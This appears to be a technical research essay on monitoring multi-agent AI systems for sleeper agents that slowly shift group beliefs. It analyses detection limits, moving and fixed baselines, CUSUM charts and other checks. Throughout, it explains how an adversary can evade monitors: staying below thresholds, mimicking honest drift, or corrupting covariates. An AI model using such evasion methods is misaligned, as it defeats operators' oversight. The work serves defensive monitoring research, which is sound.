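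Physics also limits what a single false sensor can achieve. If it reports a falling water level while water flows in and the outlet is closed, the readings contradict one another, and a detector that models them together can detect the contradiction. The other sensors keep measuring the real plant, whatever the false one reports. Honest agents lack this independence when their answers come from one another. As a false answer spreads, their answers increasingly agree with it, so comparing agents becomes less effective at revealing it.

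## Whether any monitor can meet both demands

The water-plant and traffic detectors suggest that the conflict between adaptivity and security depends on the regularity of honest behaviour. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can meet both demands, but their theorem proves a weaker result.

### What Theorem 2 proves

Theorem 2, which Helm and colleagues call the learning-security tradeoff, states that a moving-baseline chart satisfies adaptivity but fails security, and that a fixed chart satisfies security but fails adaptivity. The proof covers only the two failures.

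| Claim | Support | Where it stops holding |
|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline fails security | Theorem 1 | Honest agents soon relearn the truth |
| Fixed chart fails adaptivity | A short proof | Legitimate change stays small |
| Moving baseline satisfies adaptivity | One simulated run | Legitimate change is abrupt |
| Fixed chart satisfies security | None | The hostile displacement stays small |

The third claim does not hold in general. An abrupt legitimate change sets off a moving-baseline chart as reliably as an abrupt hostile change does, so the chart fails both demands when news is abrupt. The theory could not have supported the claim, because it leaves out legitimate change.

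The fourth claim must assume a minimum attack size. A hostile shift of 0.1σ raises the alarm probability of a fixed chart with k = 3 from 0.270% to 0.283% per step. The chart then raises an alarm after about 353 steps on average, compared with 370 steps for a false alarm when there is no attack.

Theorem 2 shows that two particular designs each fail to meet one demand. It does not cover charts that accumulate evidence, monitors designed with some knowledge of honest change, or combinations of several charts.

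### The first version and the revision

The summary of the first version, from May 2026, states without qualification that "either agents in a system cannot learn or the system is susceptible to adversaries". The theorem, however, is about monitors. A fixed chart does not prevent agents from learning, but the operator has to deal with the false alarms when they do. The theory section of that version also states that, for any adaptive control scheme, a sleeper agent can shift the group's coordinate "by an arbitrary amount" without detection.

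The revision improves on the first version by presenting the general tradeoff as a conjecture and by restricting the adversary's target to displacements below a ceiling. The first version already implied the ceiling, because it assumes that a constant defection probability p displaces the coordinate by at most C₂p on average, where C₂ is a constant. Since p cannot exceed 1, the average displacement cannot exceed C₂.

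That assumption also causes a problem for the first version's proof, which applies it to each stretch of the attack and adds up the results. The defection probability is the same in every stretch, so the assumption should also apply to the whole attack. The total displacement is then at most C₂p, which shrinks as the adversary slows down.

### Honest and hostile records that look alike

A more general argument starts from the monitor's record, which is everything it collects by some deadline, for example 2,000 values of the group's coordinate. Chance affects the record, so each honest history and each attack produces a probability distribution over possible records. If an attack produces the same distribution as some honest history, every monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases.

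Suppose the true answer to a question changes from A to B, and ten agents learn this first-hand and pass it on. In a second group the true answer is still A, but ten sleeper agents start to answer B at the same time and in the same way. A monitor that records only the agents' answers has the same distribution of records for both groups, so if it catches 95% of such attacks, it also raises a false alarm in 95% of such honest changes.

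The sleeper in Helm and colleagues' simulations is easier to catch, at least for a monitor that reads the answers, because the sleeper always gives the same odd phrase, which no honest history would produce. The argument requires an adversary whose false answers could have been true and whose sleepers spread them the way real news would spread.

Most attacks will resemble honest change only roughly. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. An alarm is such an event, and therefore

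detection probability ≤ false alarm probability + d

as Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, recall before they turn to harder cases. The bound also holds for monitors that make random decisions.

For a single normally distributed measurement, a shift of 0.1σ gives d = 0.04, so a monitor that looks at one measurement can detect the shift at most four percentage points more often than it raises a false alarm. For 2,000 independent measurements, d rises to 0.97. A limit on the alarm probability at each step, such as the one in Theorem 1, is therefore little help in judging what an operator could learn from the whole record.

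Summarizing the record can lower d but never raise it. Two histories can give the same iso-mirror coordinate even when the agents' answers differ. Helm and colleagues expect the tradeoff to persist for monitors that also read reasoning traces or memory writes, but call this an open question.

### Sets of possible histories

An operator does not know in advance which honest history or which attack will occur. The monitor therefore needs a low false alarm probability under every honest history it should tolerate and a high detection probability under every attack it should catch.

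This makes the adversary's task easier, because the adversary can imitate a random mixture of honest histories. Suppose honest news moves the coordinate either up or down by a large amount, and the monitor has to tolerate both. An adversary can toss a coin and imitate one or the other. The monitor's detection probability is then the average of its false alarm probabilities under the two honest histories, so it cannot exceed the larger one, even though the attack's distribution is at a distance of about 0.5 from each honest history.

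Larsson and colleagues prove that, for a single attack, every monitor's detection probability is at most its worst-case false alarm probability if and only if the attack's distribution is a mixture of honest distributions or a limit of such mixtures.

Lucien Le Cam and Charles Kraft published the version for many attacks in 1955. Let d now be the smallest total variation distance between any mixture of honest histories and any mixture of attacks. There is a monitor whose lowest detection probability exceeds its highest false alarm probability by more than ε if and only if d is greater than ε. (*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) has 2ε in place of ε because it defines the distance without a factor of one half.) Equivalently, the best monitor's highest false alarm probability and highest miss probability add up to 1 − d.

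The "only if" half of the theorem shows that no monitor can meet both demands when the sets touch or nearly touch, and the "if" half guarantees that one exists when they are well apart. With d = 0.9, for example, some monitor keeps the sum of its two worst error probabilities at 10%. The theorem does not give a method for computing that monitor's decisions, and the operator must first be able to describe both sets.

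Kraft's theorem requires all the distributions to have densities relative to one common reference measure. Normal distributions with different means meet this condition, but many looser assumptions do not guarantee it, including the assumption in Helm and colleagues' theory that measurements are merely sub-Gaussian. Larsson and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases by adding further limits to the sets of mixtures.

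One of their examples shows why the extension matters. The measurement is an unknown number between 0 and 1 that never changes under honest behaviour, but a new random number at every step under attack. The distance between the two sets of mixtures is 1, the largest possible, yet no monitor can distinguish honest behaviour from an attack using one measurement. With two measurements, the monitor can simply raise an alarm if they differ.

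The conjecture of Helm and colleagues applies "under appropriate regularity conditions", which they do not specify, and "against all adversaries". These include adversaries that move the group by a negligible amount or not at all, which no monitor detects. Without a minimum displacement, the conjecture is therefore true but uninformative for an operator. With a minimum, it is true for some sets of honest histories and false for others. Two cases with independent, normally distributed measurements show how large the difference is.

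### A known, constant baseline

In the simplest case, honest agents keep the measurement at a known, constant mean, and an attack raises that mean permanently. The operator averages 2,000 measurements taken after the attack began. The standard deviation of this average is σ/√2000, or 0.0224σ, so a limit three standard deviations above the baseline is 0.067σ above it. The false alarm probability is 0.135%, because only the upper limit is used.

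For a 95% chance of detection, the shifted mean must lie another 1.645 standard deviations of the average above the limit. The smallest shift that the operator can find this reliably is therefore

(3 + 1.645) × 0.0224σ ≈ 0.10σ

Detecting a shift of aσ takes (4.645/a)² steps, which is 22 steps for 1σ, about 2,200 for 0.1σ and about 216,000 for 0.01σ. No other test with the same false alarm probability does better. If the shift is 0.01σ and the operator has only 2,000 measurements, the best possible chance of detection is about 0.5%.

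A monitor can meet both demands here, provided the security demand covers only shifts of at least 0.10σ that last 2,000 steps. The adaptivity demand is easy to meet because honest agents never move the mean.

In practice the operator has to estimate the baseline, and longer monitoring does not reduce the error in that estimate. With 200 calibration measurements, no test can detect a shift smaller than 0.33σ at these error rates, even with unlimited later data. Detecting a shift of 0.1σ takes at least 2,200 calibration measurements, and about 4,300 if the monitoring period is equally long.

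An adversary can still do some harm by staying below the threshold. Ramtin and colleagues measure the total damage before detection as the delay multiplied by a function of how much the attack changes the distribution. One natural choice of function makes the damage proportional to the size of the shift times its duration in steps. For a CUSUM that raises a false alarm every 10,000 steps on average, their formulas then give the greatest damage for a shift of about 0.033σ. The CUSUM detects this shift after about 2,300 steps, when the damage has reached 77, compared with 15 for a shift of 1σ and 9 for 0.001σ.

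Ramtin and colleagues show that the most damaging shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the time between false alarms, while the damage it does is proportional to that square root. An operator who wants false alarms to be a hundred times rarer therefore has to accept ten times as much damage. An adversary can also increase the variance instead of moving the mean, and a 1% increase is about as hard to detect as a mean shift of 0.007σ.

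### A known limit on honest drift

In the second case, the starting level is unknown and the honest mean may drift in any way, as long as it never changes by more than B per step. The operator fits a straight line to the last n measurements and compares its slope with B. The fitted slope is a weighted average of the changes from one step to the next, so honest drift cannot push its expected value above B.

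The standard deviation of the fitted slope is about σ√(12/n³), which falls quickly because later measurements are further from the start of the line. If the group drifts faster than B by an amount x, the operator detects the excess with the same error rates as before when

x = 4.645σ√(12/n³)

For x = 0.001σ per step, n is about 640.

| Drift in excess of B, per step | Steps to detection | Excess displacement by then |
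|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | 140 | 1.4σ |
| 0.001σ | 640 | 0.64σ |
| 0.0001σ | 3,000 | 0.30σ |

Slowing down does not help an adversary who exceeds the limit, because a slower attack lasts longer but moves the group less before the operator finds it.

A monitor can never distinguish adversarial drift within the limit from honest drift, because honest agents could have followed the same path. If the honest agents are not drifting, the adversary can use the whole limit. With B = 0.01σ per step, it can move the group by 5σ in 500 steps, and no monitor of this coordinate will detect the attack more often than it raises a false alarm on an honest group drifting the same way. As on a moving-baseline chart, honest drift reduces how far the adversary can push the group in the same direction and increases how far it can push in the opposite direction.

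A monitor can thus be adaptive towards all drift up to B and secure against any lasting drift clearly above B. Whether this is useful depends on how small B is. If an operator sets B high to avoid false alarms, an adversary can also cause drift up to B without raising an alarm.

Both cases assume independent measurements. If neighbouring measurements instead have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically, the same shift takes about three times as many steps in the first case, and the wait for an excess of 0.001σ per step in the second case grows from about 640 steps to about 920.

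Honest change may also have no fixed limit. Suppose the honest mean takes a random step each time, with a standard deviation of 0.05σ. A hostile drift of 0.001σ per step then takes at least 54,000 steps to detect, because the honest group typically wanders about 12σ in that time. By then the adversary has moved the group by at least 54σ. If the honest drift were known and steady, the monitor would detect the same hostile drift before it moved the group by 1σ.

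### Why forgetting matters

A moving-baseline chart is insecure because it combines location invariance with a limited memory. Location invariance means that adding the same constant to every measurement does not affect the alarm decision. Helm and colleagues attribute their result to this property, and argue that the result therefore extends to any monitor that re-estimates its baseline from recent data. But the slope test above is also location-invariant and detects steady drift, so location invariance alone does not explain the insecurity.

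For this combination, the weakness is general. Suppose a location-invariant monitor uses only the latest 201 measurements, as a chart with w = 200 does, and has a false alarm rate of 0.27%. If a group at rest starts to drift by 0.00005σ per step, it moves only 0.01σ over those measurements. Whatever its statistic or limits, the monitor then raises an alarm at no more than 0.31% of steps, although the group moves 5σ in 100,000 steps.

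A monitor with a longer memory detects slower drift, but it also flags slower honest drift unless the operator can specify how much honest drift to expect.

### Honest changes of a known kind

Lau and Tay (2019) study a related problem in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*. They want to detect a failing motor bearing from its vibrations, but the vibrations also change when the motor goes from idle to active. They call this harmless change a nuisance change. A failing bearing vibrates differently in each state, so there are four distributions of vibrations, one for each combination of an idle or active motor and a healthy or faulty bearing.

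For every possible starting point within a window of recent data, their rule compares how probable the data would be with a faulty bearing and with a healthy one. In the healthy case, it assumes the motor changed state at whichever moment makes the data most probable, or not at all. It raises an alarm when the data are at least e^b times as probable with the faulty bearing, where b is a threshold. The average time to a false alarm is at least e^b/2, no matter when the nuisance change happens. For large b, the worst average delay is at most about b/I, where I measures how strongly one measurement favours the true faulty distribution over the closest healthy one.

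In one of their simulations, the nuisance change moves the mean from 0 to 2 and the fault raises the variance from 1 to 10, which gives I = 3.34. If false alarms should be at least 10,000 steps apart on average, b is 9.9 and the delay is about three steps. The rule meets both demands here because it ignores the nuisance change and still detects the fault quickly.

This stops working when the honest and hostile changes are too similar. Suppose the honest change raises the mean by 1σ and the hostile one raises it by 1.1σ. Then I is only 0.005 and the bound on the delay is about 2,000 steps. If the two changes are identical, I is zero and the bound is infinite. Lau and Tay prove that, for large b, their rule is optimal if the fault does not resemble the nuisance change too closely, but they do not guarantee this otherwise.

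They also tested a simpler procedure that first looks for either kind of change and, after a harmless one, starts looking for faults relative to the new state. Across 4,096 simulated signals, it was slower than their rule when false alarms had to be rare. Any mistake in the first stage carries over into the second, much as it would for an operator who wrongly classifies an alarm as a harmless change and recalibrates the chart.

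A motor has two states that engineers can measure in advance, and the model allows only one nuisance change. Agents that follow the news can go through any number of legitimate changes, to states nobody has seen. The survey *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists as an open question how to distinguish legitimate learning from "adversarially induced belief drift", and how to remove the effects of an attack without destroying what agents have usefully learned.

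### Who chooses first

Helm and colleagues also conjecture that monitoring is a game in which every fixed monitor has some adversary that evades it, and every fixed adversary has some monitor that detects it. Their Theorem 1 supports the first claim for moving-baseline charts, but they have not yet formalised the second.

Neither statement holds without further conditions. The first fails if honest agents keep a known, constant mean. In that case, the 2,000-step average catches at least 95% of attacks that shift the mean by 0.104σ or more throughout that period, so an adversary who needs such a shift cannot reliably evade it. The second fails if an adversary perfectly imitates a mixture of honest histories, since even a monitor designed with full knowledge of the attack cannot detect it. But the second does hold for any lasting displacement in the setting of Theorem 1, given a fixed baseline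 and enough data, because the healthy group never changes there.

The two statements can both be true because a different side chooses last in each. Suppose an operator can question the agents about either the weather or share prices each day, but not both, and a sleeper lies about only one of them. If the operator always asks about the weather, the sleeper lies about share prices and is never caught. But if the sleeper always lies about share prices, the operator asks about those and always catches it.

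The results of Ramtin and colleagues show how much a side can gain by moving last. The table uses their CUSUM formulas with a known baseline. In the middle column, the shift stays the same while the operator lowers the false alarm rate. In the last column, the adversary learns the new rate and reduces the shift from 0.01σ to 0.001σ.

| Average steps between false alarms | Delay, shift stays at 0.1σ | Delay, adversary adjusts the shift |
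|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 605 | 5,640 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 564,000 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer multiplies the detection delay by 2.5 against the constant shift and by 100 against an adversary who adjusts.

Random choices can remove the advantage of moving last. If the operator tosses a coin each day to choose the subject, the sleeper has a 50% chance of being caught whichever lie it tells, even if it knows about the coin. The sleeper can toss its own coin to limit any operator to a 50% chance of catching it. Larsson and colleagues prove the general result using a minimax theorem by Ky Fan. If monitors can randomise, and the sets of honest histories and attacks include all mixtures and their limits, the best guarantee is the same whichever side commits first. That guarantee is the distance d between the two sets, so randomising cannot help when they overlap.

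Randomising the alarm can help a great deal when the operator knows little about how the measurement is distributed. In an example from Larsson and colleagues, the monitor sees a single measurement between 0 and 1. Suppose this is the share of agents that give a certain answer, and the operator knows only that its average is at most 20% under honest behaviour and at least 50% under attack. The best monitor raises an alarm with a probability equal to the measured share. Its false alarm probability is then at most 20% and its detection probability at least 50%.

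Every fixed threshold does worse. With a threshold of 40%, for example, an honest group could reach a share of exactly 40% half the time and 0% otherwise, which gives a false alarm probability of 50%. An attack could push the share to 100% one time in six and keep it just below 40% otherwise, which gives a detection probability of 17%.

Choosing at random between a fixed-baseline chart and a moving-baseline chart does not resolve the conflict between them. After a long, slow drift, the fixed chart raises an alarm almost every time and the moving one almost never, whether the drift is benign or hostile. Choosing each chart with equal probability therefore raises an alarm about half the time for both kinds of drift.

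A mixture monitor tests for many possible attacks at once. The operator lists attacks with different starting times and speeds, and for each one calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record under that attack divided by its probability under honest behaviour. The monitor raises an alarm when the average of these ratios is large enough. With 100 attacks on the list, the average is at least a hundredth of the true attack's ratio, so the alarm is raised by the time that ratio reaches 100 times the level required by a monitor designed for that attack alone. This often adds only a modest delay, because the ratio usually grows exponentially with the number of measurements after a lasting shift. One monitor can therefore cover many adversaries without the operator knowing which is present, but only those whose records differ from honest ones.

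## Information that separates legitimate from hostile change

If honest and hostile change leave the same record, no monitor can separate them, so the operator needs to record something that differs between the two. The options considered here are measurements of the environment, questions with known answers, comparisons between agents, trusted references and logs of what agents do. Helm and colleagues tested none of them as an alarm rule. The practical evidence comes mostly from bridges, hospitals and sensor networks, and the figures for agents below are calculations.

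### Measuring the environment

If legitimate change comes from the environment, the operator can measure the environment and subtract its effect. Mandel did this in 1969 for the hours that postal workers needed to sort mail. The hours rise with the volume of mail, so he fitted a regression line to predict hours from volume and charted the residual, which is the actual hours minus the predicted hours. *A Review and Critique of Auxiliary Information-Based Process Monitoring Methods* (Saleh, Woodall and colleagues, 2021) traces several later types of chart to Mandel's.

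For a group of agents, let x be the number of true answers that changed in the last 100 steps. Suppose clean data show that the group's coordinate averages 44 + 3x, with residuals that have a standard deviation of 2. After seven changes the prediction is 65, so a measurement of 66 raises no alarm, although it is above the ordinary chart's upper limit of 62. After two changes the prediction is 50, so a measurement of 58 is four standard deviations too high and raises an alarm, although it is within the ordinary limits. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) describes both errors of a chart that does not adjust for the environment. Such a chart can flag a healthy process when the environment is extreme, and it can miss a fault that is masked by variation the environment would have explained.

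For example, a railway bridge in Belgium vibrates at a natural frequency that falls as its steel warms up. Wittenberg, Mendler and colleagues (2024), in *Covariate-Adjusted Functional Data Analysis for Structural Health Monitoring*, predicted this frequency from temperature and humidity and charted the prediction error. The two variables explained 54% of the variation in frequency, compared with 25% for a model that used only the time of day and the date. Builders began to strengthen the bridge on 15 May 2019, and a chart that averages over recent days raised its first alarm about the work on 26 May. It had also raised false alarms on two days in January. The work was a large, lasting change, so this test provides little evidence of how well the method detects small ones.

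Hospitals adjust for their patients' risk in a similar way. A CUSUM of deaths after surgery may raise an alarm because the patients are sicker, even if the surgeons work as well as before. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* credits Steiner and colleagues with the first risk-adjusted chart, which accounts for each patient's risk before the operation. The death of a high-risk patient then counts for less than the death of a low-risk one.

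Regression adjusts only for what the operator measures. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* makes this point about patients, whose unrecorded illnesses can still distort comparisons between hospitals. For agents, a count of changed answers would miss a single piece of news that alters many opinions at once. Regression is still worth using when the operator has a rough measure of the news, such as this count, but no list of the true answers.

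### When the adjustment hides an attack

A residual chart fails if the adversary can influence the environmental measure. Suppose the agents' coordinate moves by Δy and the environmental measure by Δx, while the fitted slope is β. The residual then moves by

Δy − βΔx

which is zero if Δx = Δy/β. In the example above, with a slope of 3, a hostile displacement of 9 leaves no trace if the count of changed answers is also too high by 3. Saleh and colleagues derived this for a related family of charts, which adjust a measurement using a second variable whose mean supposedly never changes. In their simulated example, the chart raised no alarm in 175 samples after a large shift. With a stable second variable, it would have detected the same shift after 3.3 samples on average.

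The chart can also raise false alarms, because the residual moves when the second variable shifts and the process does not follow. With a correlation of 0.75 between the two, a shift of one standard error in the second variable alone reduced the average time between false alarms from 200 samples to 21. For agents, this could happen when the operator's news feed reports events before the agents learn of them.

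British hospitals may have influenced how their own mortality statistics were adjusted. These statistics compare a hospital's deaths with the number expected from its patients' conditions, and recording a patient as receiving palliative care raises the expected number. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity* reports a drastic increase from 2006 to 2013 in the share of deaths recorded under palliative care, and treats it as manipulation. The increase alone does not prove manipulation, since real palliative care may also have grown, but the example shows why the monitored party should not supply the data used for adjustment. An operator of agents should get weather data from a weather service and share prices from an exchange, never from the agents' reports.

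Saleh and colleagues also advise monitoring the second variable itself. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) gives an example from water samples. Once a regression took dissolved oxygen into account, samples that an earlier chart had flagged fell within the limits, while a separate check of the oxygen levels flagged three samples. With agents, an operator could use such a check to see that the news was unusual, but would need a second, independent source to determine whether it was genuine.

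### When the relation itself changes

Agents might start to follow the news more closely, for example after an update to their memory. Suppose the slope in the example rises from 3 to 4 while the average coordinate at the usual two changes stays the same. After seven changes, the coordinate then averages 70 instead of the predicted 65. The average residual is 2.5 standard deviations, and nearly a third of the measurements cross the upper limit although nothing is wrong. The operator could keep re-estimating the regression from recent data, but the intercept or slope would then absorb a slow hostile drift, just as a moving baseline does.

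The environment can also affect the variances of sensor readings and the correlations between them, as Neumann and Wittenberg (2026) report in *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring*, and adjusting the mean does not remove these effects. Agents probably disagree more while news is spreading. If this raises the standard deviation of the residuals from 2 to 3, limits set at ±6 are only two standard deviations from the mean instead of three, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.27% to 4.6%.

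Even a correct adjustment does not keep the false alarm rate constant. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) calculated how these charts behave in more than 100,000 scenarios and found that false alarms became rarer as patients' average risk increased. The operator also has to allow for errors in the estimated regression, as *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) does by resampling past data.

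News of a new kind is also a problem, because the regression has no data for it. The bridge had no days that were both freezing and very humid, and the surface that Wittenberg and colleagues fitted has a meaningless spike for those conditions. An alarm under such conditions may only mean that the prediction was bad.

### Questions whose answers do not change

The operator can avoid most of these problems by asking the agents questions whose true answers never change. The chart tracks the share of correct answers and needs only a fixed lower limit. Honest learning should not reduce this share, so the operator has no reason to update the baseline, and a slow attack cannot gradually shift it.

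Suppose five agents, as in Helm and colleagues' main simulations, each answer 40 such questions, which gives 200 answers per check. If the normal accuracy is 0.98 and the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 200) ≈ 0.0099

and the lower limit at three standard deviations is about 0.95. Ten wrong answers put the accuracy just below this limit. That happens by chance in 0.75% of healthy checks, more often than a normal distribution suggests, because the number of errors is skewed. If the operator waits for 11 wrong answers, false alarms occur in 0.25% of checks, and a fall in accuracy to 0.90 still raises an alarm at a single check with a probability of 99%. In a group of five, one sleeper agent causes such a fall by itself if it lies in about 41% of its answers. This assumes that it answers the monitor as it answers other agents.

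A smaller fall in accuracy takes longer to detect. If accuracy falls to 0.97, a single check raises an alarm only 4% of the time, but the average over 50 independent checks would almost certainly reveal the fall. Accumulating evidence over time does not conflict with learning here, because the true answers stay the same.

Shared memories weaken these figures. The agents learn most fixed answers from one another, so if an answer is corrupted as it passes between them, several may hold the same wrong version. In the extreme case, all five agents give identical answers, and the operator has only 40 independent answers instead of 200.

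| Relation between agents' answers | Alarm rule | False alarms per check | Chance of detecting a fall to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11 of 200 answers wrong | 0.25% | 99% |
| Identical | 3 of 40 questions wrong | 4.6% | 78% |
| Identical | 4 of 40 questions wrong | 0.8% | 58% |
| Identical | 5 of 40 questions wrong | 0.1% | 37% |

The second row shows what happens if the operator keeps the first row's rule, because two questions that all five agents get wrong produce ten wrong answers and three produce 15. Repeating the check soon afterwards helps little, since the agents look up the same stored answers. The operator can get more independent evidence by adding questions than by adding agents.

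Helm and colleagues plot the honest agents' accuracy during their attacks but set no lower limit for it. Accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one. A fixed limit could therefore have caught the slow attack if accuracy on the fixed questions fell far enough.

Their sleeper, however, is easy for this check to detect because it answers every question with the same phrase. An adversary who lies only about changing questions leaves the accuracy on fixed questions at 0.98, so asking more fixed questions will not reveal the attack. The check also has to separate wrong answers from missing ones, because a few new agents with empty memories would reply "I don't know" and lower the score without any attack.

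### Comparing agents with one another

Another approach compares agents at the same moment, which removes any change that the whole group shares. The operator subtracts the group's median position on the map from each agent's position and charts the difference. Suppose five agents are at 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52. News that moves all of them by 20 also moves the median by 20, so the differences stay the same. If only one agent then moves by another 10, its difference changes by about 10. With five agents, the median stays close to the honest positions as long as no more than two agents are compromised.

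Engineers have studied a related problem with sensors that are Byzantine, meaning they can fail in any way, including by sending deliberately false data. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) shows that one such sensor can ruin a CUSUM that pools data from all sensors. The compromised sensor can report values so extreme that the total soon crosses the threshold even without a real change. To keep false alarms rare, the operator has to raise the threshold, which delays the detection of real changes.

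Their remedy is to run a separate CUSUM for each sensor and wait for alarms from m + 1 sensors, where m is the maximum number that may be compromised. At least one alarm must then come from an uncompromised sensor. This works only if fewer than half of the sensors are compromised, since otherwise the compromised ones can prevent detection by not raising alarms. The table applies their formulas to five sensors and a real change of one standard deviation per step, with false alarms 10,000 steps apart on average.

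| Rule | Compromised sensors | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled CUSUM | 0 | about 4 |
| Pooled CUSUM | 1 | at least 3,800 |
| Wait for the second alarm | 1 | at most about 36 |

Later work covers harder versions of the problem. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) allows several compromised sensors and a change that affects only some of the uncompromised ones. *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2019) covers compromised sensors that work together.

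This research aims to detect a change in the environment despite compromised sensors, whereas an operator of agents wants to ignore such changes and find the compromised agents. The counting rule could still help confirm news. If at most m agents are compromised, and m + 1 agents report the same new answer from their own observations, at least one honest agent has observed it. But Bayraktar and Lai assume that each sensor observes independently. An agent that repeats what it heard from a sleeper adds a report without adding an observation, so the rule can confirm a false answer that started with one agent.

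The assumption that the environment moves every agent at once also fails in Helm and colleagues' simulation, where the first agent to learn a new true answer has to pass it on. At first, it disagrees with all the others, as a sleeper would, so the comparison flags the best-informed agent. The operator could tolerate disagreement for as long as news normally takes to spread, but a false answer can also spread during that time.

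Comparing agents with one another is useful mainly at the beginning of an attack. Once most agents repeat the false answer, the median moves with them and the truthful agents become the outliers. The rate of disagreement does not reveal the attack at that stage either. If a share q of the agents gives the false answer and the rest give the true one, two randomly chosen agents disagree with probability of about 2q(1 − q), which is 18% when a tenth of the group has been converted, 50% when half has, and 18% again when nine tenths have. In runs with 50 questions, a single sleeper eventually got its answer into the memory of every honest agent, at every group size that Helm and colleagues tried.

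### Keeping a trusted reference

A reference that the adversary cannot reach avoids this weakness. The simplest is a frozen copy of the agents, with their memories as they were on a trusted date. The operator asks the live agents and the copy the same questions and charts the difference between their answers. This removes the effect of changes common to both, such as an update to the underlying language model. But the copy does not learn, so legitimate learning increases the difference, as it does on a fixed chart.

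An isolated group that keeps learning is more useful. Its agents receive the same first-hand news as the main group but never exchange messages with it. Genuine news changes the answers of both groups, while a false answer that spreads by conversation affects only the main group. The isolated group is an imperfect practical version of the attack-free group in Theorem 1.

Comparing the main group with an isolated one is imperfect, partly because both groups vary randomly. If each has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, and detecting a given shift takes twice as many steps. With independent measurements and a known baseline difference, detecting a hostile shift of 0.1σ takes about 4,300 steps instead of 2,200. Steady legitimate drift causes less trouble than on a fixed chart. If the isolated group learns 50 steps later than the main one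 and the drift is 0.01σ per step, the difference settles at 0.5σ instead of growing without limit, and the operator can include this in the baseline. Sudden news can still cause false alarms until the slower group catches up.

The isolated group does not help if it contains the same fault. A copied sleeper agent would become active at the same time as the original, so both groups would change together. False information in the common news feed would also reach both. Where questions have no true answer, such as which flower is the prettiest, the two groups may settle on different opinions even if both are healthy.

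Verified records cover questions whose answers change over time, which known-answer questions miss. The operator keeps a dated list of true answers from an outside source, such as closing share prices, and checks a random sample of the agents' answers against it. If 5% of the answers are false, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one false answer.

When the correct answer to a question changes over time, many wrong answers are just outdated. The operator should therefore sort answers into those that are current, those that are outdated and those that were never true. Honest agents that learn slowly give more outdated answers, whereas the sleeper's phrase in the simulation was never true. Suppose honest agents give a never-true answer once in a thousand replies, and the operator raises an alarm at three or more such answers in a sample of 200. About 0.1% of independent checks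 then raise a false alarm. If the rate of never-true answers rises to 5%, a single check detects the change with a probability of more than 99%. At 2%, the probability is about 76%.

This check misses an adversary who repeats an answer that used to be true, and it works only on subjects with reliable records. But it needs records only for the sampled questions, so an operator who cannot look up every answer can still use it.

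### Logs of tool calls and memory writes

All the checks so far look at what agents say. Helm and colleagues suggest that internal activations, reasoning traces, tool calls or memory writes could reveal adversarial drift earlier, even if the tradeoff persists.

If each agent stored the name of the agent that supplied an answer along with the answer, an operator could use a log of memory writes to trace a new answer to its source. A true answer should lead to an agent that observed it directly, for example by calling a weather service, while a false one might lead to an agent that made no such call. The sources can differ in this way even when the group's coordinate is the same.

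Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of honest changes lead back to a recorded observation, but only 10% of attacks do. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the observation is missing then flags 1% of honest changes and detects 90% of attacks, even if the agents' answers give no information. This example shows that the tradeoff need not be equally severe for every kind of record. The rule works at any speed of change because it does not depend on how far the group has moved.

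The check fails if the attack produces a normal log. A compromised agent may call the weather service and then misreport the result, so the log should include the service's response, and the agent should not be able to edit the log. False information from outside is harder to detect this way. If an honest agent finds an invented claim on the web, as in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, the log shows an ordinary query and an accurate copy of a false article.

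The operator's choice of what to count in the logs also matters. The number of calls to each tool changes whenever agents get new tools or new tasks, so a chart of these counts must use either a fixed baseline that goes out of date, as in Rath's stability index, or a moving baseline that can incorporate the effects of an attack. The share of new answers that can be traced to a recorded observation should change much less as agents learn, so it is a better candidate for a fixed limit.

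## Rules for updating the baseline and for stopping the system

An operator without reliable outside information still has to decide which measurements may enter the baseline. The moving-baseline chart adds every measurement after one step, including those that raised an alarm. Stricter rules delay the update, withhold it, or require a person to approve it. An operator can also let the agents' answers drift and limit the harm they do.

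### Updating only when the data look normal

Cautious learning rules update a chart's baseline only when the chart shows little sign of a fault. Zago and Capizzi (2023), in *Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability*, describe a tradeoff in which continuously updating the baseline reduces random error but lets undetected faults distort it. Their rule is a compromise between a fixed baseline and continuous updating, and makes an update less likely when a fault looks likely. In simulations, it detected small and early shifts better than continuous updating, and large or late ones about equally well.

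Capizzi and Masarotto (2019), in *CautiousLearning*, a package for the statistics language R, use a delay instead. New measurements wait outside the baseline, and the chart admits them together once they look normal enough. Huberts and colleagues examined this rule in 2022. If d measurements are waiting, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the current baseline, the chart updates when

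sum of [(x − m)/s]² over the waiting measurements < A·d − B

with A = 1.5 and B = 50 as the original settings. On a healthy process, each term of the sum averages about 1. The left side then grows by 1 per step and the right side by 1.5, so the right side makes up its deficit of 50 after about 100 steps. A shift of δ standard deviations raises the average term to 1 + δ² and delays the update to about

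50/(0.5 − δ²)

steps. If the shift exceeds 0.71σ, the left side grows faster than the right, and on average no update happens.

Smaller shifts can enter the baseline before the chart detects them. A shift of 0.5σ delays the update only to about step 200, and a Shewhart chart designed for 500 steps between false alarms takes 202 steps on average to detect it. In simulations of charts designed for 370 steps between false alarms, with an initial baseline of 50 measurements, faulty data entered the baseline before the first alarm in more than 60% of the charts.

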